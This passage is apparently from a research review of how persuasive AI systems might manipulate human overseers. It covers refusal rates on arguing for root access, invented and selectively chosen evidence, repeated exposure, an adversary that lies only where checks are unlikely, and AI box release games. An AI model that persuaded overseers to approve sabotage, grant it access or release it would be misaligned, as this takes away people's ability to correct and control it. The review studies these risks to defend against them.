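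In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained the persuader itself by reinforcement learning, rather than choosing among its replies. Two small models played the prosecutor in historical London trials and earned reward for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised one model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points and the other's from 37 to 86, out of a possible 90. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

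These gains are far larger than the reward model's, but the juror was another language model and no person read the arguments. The inventions from late in training were easier for a model to recognise when it could see the evidence, so the prosecutors may have learned a weakness of this one juror. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators and found that training on human approval raised their error rates. However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) reports serious faults in the training set-up and a failure to reproduce the simulated part of one result after correcting them.

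### Willingness to argue for harmful positions

A model that can persuade but refuses to try will look weak in an experiment. FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), measures refusal separately. The researchers tell a model to persuade a simulated user who strongly doubts a statement, and a second model judges whether each message tries to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, requests that would undermine human control of AI, and incitement to plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

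The measure counts an attempt "regardless of the attempt's success". A score of 100% means that the model tried to persuade every time, but it isn't evidence that the model would have convinced anyone. The researchers chose this measure partly because it would be unethical to test success on people when the subject is kidnapping.

Models vary widely in their willingness to attempt harmful persuasion, and that willingness can change quickly. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o refused to argue for plainly harmful acts between 10% and 40% of the time, but almost never refused after further training designed to remove its safeguards. Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted such persuasion less than 10%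 of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always attempted it, up from 35% of the time for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended on its reasoning setting, falling from about 90% when it reasoned briefly to about 25% when it reasoned at length.

The category closest to an overseer's work is undermining control, which includes statements such as "You should grant me root access to the system." GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time on this category and on conspiracy theories. The evaluation library Inspect Evals' *APE* gives results from March 2026 for three older models:

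| Model | Attempts, undermining control | Attempts, plainly harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 0% |

So a model whose safety training stops it from arguing for kidnapping may still argue for its own access to a computer. But the models were following explicit instructions, so these figures don't show that they would do this unprompted.

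Refusals can distort results with human participants as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. An AI then argued either for the theory or against it. In the last experiment, which used newer models, the researchers also counted how often each model really argued for the theory when told to:

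| Model | Argued for the theory | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories it was asked to promote, so its result in the last column reflects its willingness to promote them and leaves its ability unknown. A test meant to protect overseers would need a version of the model without these refusals.

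### Facts, invented facts and selected facts

A stronger persuader might offer better evidence, or it might be better at manipulation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to separate the two in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. An AI argued against the theory, and in the first experiment the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

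| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, instructing the AI to avoid evidence, clearly weakened the effect. The AI turned instead to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which did little, though an intensive search might have found better ones. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so warmth or apparent neutrality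 may have had smaller effects. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed sources, precision and reasoning together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

The levers study also supports this, since the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between its conditions. Among the kind of persuaders researchers have tested, the more skilled ones seem to give more evidence, or at least more text that looks like evidence.

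In *Just the Facts*, the AI mostly argued for the better-supported side and had real evidence to offer. The results were much the same in experiments where an AI argued for conspiracy theories, about nine in ten of which were false. In the first of those experiments, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against one. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. They could not check facts during a five-minute conversation, so an invented fact worked about as well as a real one.

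Standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it was allowed to lie and by 4.6 points when it was instructed to use only accurate arguments. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the conversations where it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as when it was allowed to lie. It could still persuade people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them.

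Lying more doesn't seem to make a model much more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 moved belief in conspiracy theories further than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro did, although 41% of its supporting claims were false, compared with more than 80% of theirs. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information and found no gain in persuasion, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion and inaccuracy did tend to rise together, though. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, and the reward model made the Llama models slightly less accurate too. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

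An overseer who is open to evidence can therefore be manipulated with false evidence. Checking individual claims would catch inventions but would miss a misleading selection of true statements. To catch that, the overseer needs a source that can supply what the AI left out. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this works. Immediately after the first experiment, another AI corrected the false claims, and average belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But an overseer may not know that anything needs correcting, or may not have a second source they can trust.

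The truth did have an advantage in producing very large changes of mind. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If such changes are harder to produce with false evidence, that is some reassurance about the worst case. It is less reassuring when an overseer is already undecided, since a small shift might be enough to get bad code approved.

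### How quickly results go out of date

The levers study finished collecting data in May 2025 and appeared seven months later. Its most advanced models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3. Two months after that, FAR.AI was reporting results for the newer GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data. A model's name alone does not identify what researchers tested, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

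In their experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by about twice as much as standard GPT-4o had. The comparison is rough because the newer models also wrote about twice as many words per conversation, and the researchers recruited the participants separately. Still, it would have been badly wrong to treat the GPT-4o result as a ceiling. The Gemini results show that models' willingness to comply can rise or fall, so refusal rates from last year's models are no better as a guide to newer ones.

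GPT-4o's successes are better evidence about later models than its failures are. A later, more capable model that is willing to try can probably talk people into whatever GPT-4o could, unless people have become warier in the meantime, and it might also succeed where GPT-4o failed. A developer that wanted to rely on a low rate would therefore have to repeat the test for every new model before deploying it, with the model's refusals removed and a serious effort to find the instructions and training that make it most persuasive.

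## Single conversations compared with repeated exposure

If each participant talks to the model only once, a developer will learn little about how an overseer would fare over a working life, even by repeating the test for every new model. Someone who reviews an AI system's work may read hundreds of its messages a month. If 1% of participants fail in a single conversation, the share of overseers who eventually fail might be anywhere from almost none to most.

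### Two worlds with the same one-time failure rate

Suppose in one world every overseer has a 1% chance of giving the adversary's answer each time they receive a manipulative message, whatever has happened before. In a second world, 2% of overseers have a 50% chance each time and the other 98% never give in. A study that sends each participant one message will find a 1% failure rate in both worlds, even with a million participants.

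The share of people who have failed at least once after $n$ messages is $1 - 0.99^n$ in the first world and $0.02 \times (1 - 0.5^n)$ in the second:

| Messages per person | Everyone slightly at risk | A few people highly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |

Screening can work if only a few people are highly at risk, but not if everyone is slightly at risk. In the first case, a company could send each applicant ten test messages and turn away anyone who gave in to one, which would catch all but about one in a thousand of the susceptible people. An amplification tree made of copies of one person would also be safe from these messages for 98% of the people it might copy, but if everyone is slightly at risk, no choice of person would make it safe.

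The total number of failures is the same in both worlds. If 100 overseers read 100 messages each, they will give in about 100 times in total, so a company that cares only about the number of bad approvals can use the one-time rate. The difference matters when a failure lasts, for instance because an overseer comes to trust the system and stops checking its work. In that case, about 63 of the 100 overseers would stop checking in the first world, and two in the second.

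### Testing the same people again

Researchers can separate the two worlds by testing each person more than once. Let $p$ be a person's chance of failing on any one message. A single test estimates the average of $p$ across people. With two tests, the researchers can also count how many people fail both times. If one test does not affect the other, that share is the average of $p^2$, and the spread of susceptibility follows from it:

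$$\operatorname{Var}(p) = P(\text{fails both}) - P(\text{fails one})^2$$

Suppose people have an average 1% risk of being manipulated in a conversation, and each person has two independent conversations. If everyone has the same risk, 0.01% of people will be manipulated both times. If 2% of people have a 50% risk and everyone else has none, 0.5% will be manipulated both times.

The version that needs the fewest trials retests only the people who gave in to the first message. Out of 1,000 participants, about ten will give in. Sending those ten a second message should make five of them give in again if they are the susceptible few, but only 0.1 on average if everyone is equally susceptible. A researcher can decide between these two possibilities by checking whether at least two of the ten give in again. This rule will be wrong about 1% of the time or less, and the test takes 1,010 trials in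 total.

People's susceptibility also changes with experience. Suppose everyone starts with a 1% risk that halves with each message as they grow warier. The share who have failed at least once goes from 1% to 1.5% to 1.7% and levels off just under 2%, which is almost exactly the curve for a population with a few highly susceptible people. Counting only how many people had ever failed would not distinguish the two populations. Risk could also rise with experience if people come to trust a system that has served them well.

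A better design would randomly assign people to receive zero, five or twenty manipulative messages before the same test message, and would keep people in the sample even if they had already failed. If the failure rate on the test message falls as the number of earlier messages grows, people are becoming warier. If the same people keep failing, susceptibility is concentrated in that group. The earlier messages should use different tricks, or participants may just recognise a repeated one. An adversary could reset a model of a person, but an experimenter can't reset a person, so comparing groups with different histories is the nearest substitute.

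### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

The longest randomised experiment so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested gradual influence on political views by assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used the same chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

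Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes/no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, so the covert result is compatible with no effect. Adjusting for each person's earlier view would make the estimate somewhat more precise.

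The chatbot argued only when users brought the policy up, so users controlled how much argument they saw. If a share $f$ of the group ever brought it up, and the chatbot had no effect on the others, the average effect on those who heard an argument was $0.034/f$. That effect is very weak if everyone raised the policy, and still only 0.07 if half did. But if only 9% did, covert argument worked on them about as well as the open conversation. A low $f$ is plausible, because an economic policy probably seldom comes up while someone is asking for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet.

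Fading may explain some of the gap too. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to wear off. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of its immediate effect remained. If each new conversation adds $d$ points and a share $\rho$ of any shift survives until the next one, regular conversations eventually produce a total shift of

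$$d\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) = \frac{d}{1-\rho}$$

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect survives each month, monthly conversations would build up to about 17 points. If the effect fades at a steady rate, 81% survives each week, and weekly conversations would build up to 52 points. The second figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, since repeated arguments lose their novelty and people who have already moved have less room to move further. But the difference between the two figures shows how much the effect of repeated exposure could depend on frequency.

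By the same formula, eight weekly exposures as strong as the open conversation would have added up to about 1.5 standard deviations, 45 times the shift that Velez and colleagues measured. Either the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue, or its covert arguments were much weaker than open ones, or repeated arguments do not add up as the formula assumes.

### Reaching people and persuading them

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen and colleagues make the underlying distinction in their framework for persuasion risks. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it:

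$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{receives}) \times P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{receives})$$

A survey experiment sets the first factor close to one by paying people to take part, but outside the laboratory it can be tiny. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign of AI persuasion in elections or on social media, even though AI beats expert human persuaders in experiments. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that the Republicans should have beaten their polls if AI messages had been winning people over late in the campaign.

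He also cites a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli calls persuasion in experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as trustworthy by default.

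Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reaches a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest, even though a chatbot can produce arguments at almost no cost.

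The election evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error would hide any realistic effect of advertising. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues studied, the average advertisement moved vote choice by less than one point, even right after viewing. AI-generated advertisements are also fixed messages, and in the levers study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. The texting campaigns did hold conversations, but CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes them as a way to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

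The low reply rate can explain the missing effect even if the laboratory results are correct. Suppose a chatbot raises support by 20 percentage points among people who talk to it, as in the strongest result Chen, Kalla and Le reported. If 1.7% of voters reply, support among all the voters it texts rises by about a third of a point, which no poll would detect. The election results are therefore consistent with the laboratory studies, but they provide almost no evidence about how often a chatbot sways the people who talk to it.

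If an overseer must read every report that an AI system files, the first factor is close to one and the second determines the outcome. The campaign above would persuade three or four of 1,000 texted voters, while the same chatbot would persuade 200 of 1,000 people who had to read its messages. An overseer's workload also determines how much of the system's text they read, so an adversary need not wait for the topic to come up. Open argument is also normal in the job, since whoever submits code usually explains why it is sound, so the experiment's open conversation seems a better guide for overseers than its covert one.

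The comparison is limited because reviewers know more about code than most voters know about economic policy, and their employers can give them tools for checking claims. An AI system that argued at length for its own trustworthiness in every bug report would also soon look odd, so it might have to hide some of its persuasion.

Experiments may also understate what AI persuaders can do to people who listen. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI's contractors rated its written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the secret experiment on Reddit, where the accounts lied freely about who they were, their success put them at the 98th percentile of users. The tests differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the value of lying, and the Reddit result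 is unpublished. But the Reddit users had asked for arguments and read them, as an overseer would. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI persuasion also has sizable effects on political behaviour.

Linch still gives more weight to the weak effects seen in the real world than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. That judgement covers a much broader set of skills, including building relationships, shaping preferences and capturing attention. An adversary facing an overseer already has the overseer's attention, so it could be worse than a professional at most of these skills and still be dangerous.

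### Five conversations with an adviser who is always wrong

An overseer might learn from experience which systems to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. In one puzzle, they had to decide whether a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

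In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to be as persuasive as it could and allowed to say false things.

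The first two experiments ended with a puzzle that participants felt unsure about. With feedback, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no difference.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the adviser had to talk participants into a mistake. The final puzzle was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

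| Adviser | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right four times before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, wrong four times before | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, right four times before | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, wrong four times before | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time talked 48% of people out of a correct answer. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, because each of these groups had about 50 people and the 95% confidence interval around the 48% runs from roughly 34% to 62%.

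Jones and colleagues compare these rates with a chance rate of about 2.8%, which they calculated from how confident participants said they were rather than measuring it in a group that answered the puzzle a second time without advice. This is probably too low, because people who call themselves 95% sure are often wrong about trick questions. The hints, which made a claim without giving reasons, are a better comparison. They moved 16% of people after four wrong answers, so the conversation seems to account for most of the 48%.

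The setting made people easier to persuade in some ways. Participants got only about half of the puzzles right, so it made sense to defer to a fluent adviser. Nobody paid them for correct answers, and the experimenters told them not to look anything up. Other features made them harder to persuade. The instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong, and the adviser sometimes conceded. GPT-4.5 did so in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones when it had to defend a false answer. After conceding, it persuaded only 8% of those who disagreed with it. GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, so a newer model might have done better than 48%.

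Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that told the truth until the end. Among participants who had seen proof that the adviser was right four times, its first false argument persuaded 67%, compared with 38% of those who had seen no proof. An adversary that knew which answers its overseer could check would tell the truth on those and lie only on the others.

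Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. After four helpful conversations, the figures were 90% and 51%, and neither increase was statistically significant. A single-conversation study may therefore underestimate trust by less than one would expect. It also misses any wariness people would develop over repeated conversations, but in the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the adviser's success showed no clear trend over the four earlier conversations.

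Participants were also bad at distinguishing an adviser that made mistakes from one that misled them on purpose. When they had feedback and the adviser was always wrong, they rated the two explanations almost equally likely. An overseer who mistakes sabotage for incompetence may correct the error and keep working with the system, when the right response would be to shut it down.

The experiments provide limited evidence about which of the two possibilities is closer to the truth. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion were 3.9 percentage points more likely to give in. How much people enjoy effortful thinking accounted for most of that link. Self-rated expertise in the subject did not predict resistance. The 3.9-point difference is small, so the questionnaire could not identify a small group of highly susceptible people, though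 such a group might still exist. Each participant in the first three experiments disagreed with the adviser in three of the five conversations. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the same people gave in each time, after adjusting for puzzle difficulty and each person's confidence.

### Overseers who rarely learn the truth

Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback is unusual outside the laboratory. People mostly ask AI systems about things they don't already know. The consequences of financial or dietary advice take time to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes. Some questions never get a definite answer.

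Overseers are in much the same position. A reviewer who approves sabotaged code may not learn of it for months, or ever if the flaw lies dormant. In an amplification tree, people answer sub-questions because nobody can check the root answer directly. The overseer's job is therefore closer to a conversation without feedback, which had the worst result when the adviser was consistently wrong, than to the arrangement in which people learned to resist.

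A company can give the overseer some feedback by thoroughly checking a random sample of items and reporting the results. If it checks 5% of items, an adversary will have told 20 lies, on average, by the time a check catches one. If the adversary lies on one item in 1,000, the overseer will go through about 20,000 items before learning of a problem, and until then every check will confirm that the system is reliable. The third experiment suggests that those confirmations could make the rare lie more likely to succeed. Concentrating the checks on the decisions that could do the most damage would help, provided that the adversary can't tell which ones the company will check.

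### Severe outcomes in ordinary use

Five conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of contact. Records of ordinary use cover much longer periods and include outcomes that no ethics committee would let an experimenter cause.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential". In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, praised a user's grandiose self-image, or passed final moral judgement on people after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user then seemed to send word for word. Severe potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but it was considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it became more common over time.

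The measure describes what a conversation might do to a person, not how many people were harmed. It also counts conversations rather than people, so a frequent user is counted many times. If severe cases occurred at random in one of every 1,000 conversations, about 10% of people would encounter one within 100 conversations. But if they all occurred among a few users who return to the same subject every day, almost no one else would ever encounter one.

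OpenAI's figures are per user and per week. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With the 700 million weekly users that Jones and colleagues mention, that is about half a million people. The share over a year would stay at 0.07% if the same people showed these signs every week, but would reach 3.6% if each week's group were an independent draw from all users. A company that can follow accounts over time could find out which is closer to the truth.

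Rates this low are also sensitive to detection errors. Suppose one user in 2,000 has such signs, and a detector flags every such user but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. About half of the people it flags will then not have the signs, even though it classifies 99.95% of users correctly.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) starts from severe cases. A delusional spiral is a run of exchanges in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. Logs of such spirals can show how one develops, which a weekly percentage or a single-conversation experiment cannot. But researchers who start from spirals cannot calculate a rate, because they don't see how many similar conversations did not become spirals.

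None of these records shows what the chatbot caused. Some people with no access to a chatbot also become psychotic or manic, and someone in the early stages of an episode may start talking to one at all hours. The chatbot might have caused the illness, worsened it, eased it or merely recorded it. To measure how much the chatbot contributed, a company would need a comparison like the one Velez and colleagues made, with users randomly assigned to versions of the model that respond differently to signs of delusion. The rise over time that Sharma and colleagues found is also ambiguous, since the models, the users and the subjects they discuss may all have changed.

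The models in these records were also not trying to make anyone ill, and nobody was searching for the messages most likely to do so. A system that was trying might produce a rate much higher than 0.07%. It might also have no more effect on most people, if severe outcomes depend on an illness that is already developing. An overseer can approve a bad change without being ill, so the rate of psychosis among users is a poor proxy for the rate of bad approvals.

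Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with greater disempowerment potential. Developers use approval ratings to train models, which makes the raters overseers. Training on these ratings could gradually favour replies that weaken the raters' judgement, even without any intent to manipulate them.

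## Experiments that use harmless targets

Unlike records of ordinary use, an experiment can include a persuader that is trying to manipulate people. Researchers replace the dangerous action with a harmless target, an action that does participants no lasting harm but that they have a real reason to refuse. They then let the persuader try as hard as ethical limits allow. For example, to test whether an AI system could talk a reviewer into approving sabotaged code, researchers can use code that never runs and withhold a £20 bonus if the reviewer approves it.

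### What makes a good target

Participants should know before the persuader starts that the action is wrong or bad for them. If they are unsure, following a fluent adviser can be sensible, so giving in is weak evidence of manipulation. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance task, participants could stake a bonus that they believed might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes are equally likely, staked money grows by 17% on average, so people who gave in to the model may have made a good choice.

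Researchers should also pay participants to refuse. Without money at stake, someone might approve the code to be agreeable or to finish early.

A full explanation afterwards must be able to undo the effect. A false belief about an invented piece of code does no damage once the participant learns the truth, but a false belief about vaccines could outlast the explanation. Finally, success should be an unambiguous action, such as pressing a button or typing a set phrase, because a shift of a few points on a rating scale is hard to interpret.

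### Wrong answers to checkable questions

A quiz provides a simple target, because the persuader can argue for an answer that everyone will later agree was wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Some questions were trivia, some paired the truth with an invented alternative (such as whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language), and some asked for forecasts two weeks ahead. The table shows the results when the persuader argued for the wrong answer.

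| Persuader | Gave the answer the persuader wanted | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Human | 35.4% | 62.4% |
| None | | 70.2% |

The rows do not add up to exactly 100% because the researchers scored agreement on forecasts by a recent trend, before anyone knew the outcome. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, so Claude's arguments account for about 15 points of error and the human persuaders' for about 8. When the forecasts are excluded, Claude lowered accuracy by about 19 points. In a follow-up with 559 people, DeepSeek v3 lowered it from 75.3% to 57.8% on questions about topics including finance and conspiracy theories.

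The baseline error rate is high because many participants did not know the answers. Jones and colleagues handled this better by having an adviser attack the answer each student was surest of, but they paid nothing for accuracy. Liu and colleagues offered a weak incentive. Everyone received £5, and the 50 most accurate of the roughly 700 people with a persuader received another £10. The bonus averages about 70 pence per person for the whole quiz, or pennies per answer. A better version would combine the two designs by testing people alone first, then paying them £1 or more for each confident answer they keep.

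The experiment does show how consent can permit a persuader to lie about its aims. Such a persuader is much closer to a real adversary than one that has to admit them. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice "may or may not be helpful". Claude's instructions described a consenting role-play and required it to claim, if asked, that it was arguing for the correct answer. An ethics committee approved the study.

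Participants became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. Its success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, while the human persuaders' rate stayed level. After participants stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. In effect, people could judge Claude's advice by the questions they could answer themselves.

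Each person faced about five misleading arguments from Claude. If everyone had the same 45.7% chance of giving in, luck alone would produce individual rates with a standard deviation of about 24 points. The actual figure was 32, which implies that people's underlying chances varied by more than 20 points around the average. For people who took the quiz alone, the same calculation gives a variation of only 11 points in how much they knew. Susceptibility therefore seems to have varied more between people than knowledge did, although anyone who caught one lie and then resisted the rest would also widen the spread.

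### Money and small forbidden acts

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on human participants with several small tasks. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes similar tests that the company later ran on an open model. In one task, "Hidden Agenda", participants believed the chatbot would help them learn something new, but it secretly tried to get them to do something for it, such as clicking a link or running code. In "Money Talks" it tried to get them to donate to charity, and in "Web of Lies" it argued for wrong answers. Gemma 2 was significantly worse than human persuaders at getting people to believe wrong answers.

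Every model got some participants to take the hidden action. *Gemma 2* attributes this to the setting, since people probably trusted a study on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Researchers can fix this by announcing a rule at the start, such as a £10 penalty for running any code the chatbot offers, so that participants who trust the researchers have a reason to refuse.

Donations are also a poor target, because people may be glad to have given. Akbulut and colleagues kept a donation in their policy task and matched the charity to the side the participant ended up supporting, so participants had no clear reason to refuse. It would be better if the money went back to the researchers. The choice of participants matters too. In the same experiment, results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so crowd workers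 in one country may be a poor guide to how reviewers in another would respond.

### Paid to keep an AI in its box

A third kind of target is a commitment that participants state in advance and are paid to keep. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe inside a sealed computer that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. They said nothing it wrote could make them release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat and to pay any gatekeeper who had not let him out by the end. Both gatekeepers who played let him out, giving up $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

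Yudkowsky wrote down his rules after the second game:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed time, at least two hours, but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to listen to reason.
- The player acting as the AI may lie and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to decide to release the AI. Tricking them into typing the words does not count.
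- The gatekeeper decides alone and cannot consult friends during the game.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

The AI box game works well as a harmless target. Nothing is really released, and the gatekeeper has announced the right answer beforehand and earns money by sticking to it. Success is also easy to observe. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a version in which the AI wins if the gatekeeper types "you are out".

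The games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal". He later played three more for much higher stakes, with gatekeepers offering thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and won one. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also self-selected. The first two doubted that they could lose, while the later ones seem to have been mostly curious.

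Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have been manipulated, or they may have found a good reason within the story to release the AI. They may also have wanted to publicise the danger of AI and thought that was worth losing $10. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he thought readers who saw the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. His concern is reasonable, since another gatekeeper might have fallen for a different argument. But an independent reader could check the transcripts without publishing them.

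*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes a later game in which the pseudonymous player Tuxedage beat a gatekeeper under stricter rules, which banned doing other things during the chat or answering every message with "k". Someone else read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. When asked later whether they stood by the decision, the gatekeeper said that after some thought they did not, and compared it to a phase they had gone through. Even a temporary change of mind would be enough for an adversary if the decision were irreversible.

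Tuxedage had reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. New opponents had to pay $300 a game and another $450 if they lost, so they were probably people who badly wanted to see how it was done. Nobody knows how many games by other players went unreported. An experiment can fix all of these faults by using an AI model as the persuader, recruiting strangers as gatekeepers and counting every game.

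### How much a warning changes the result

A gatekeeper knows from the start that the other side wants to get out. Most participants in persuasion studies know much less, and two experiments from 2026 show how much difference this makes.

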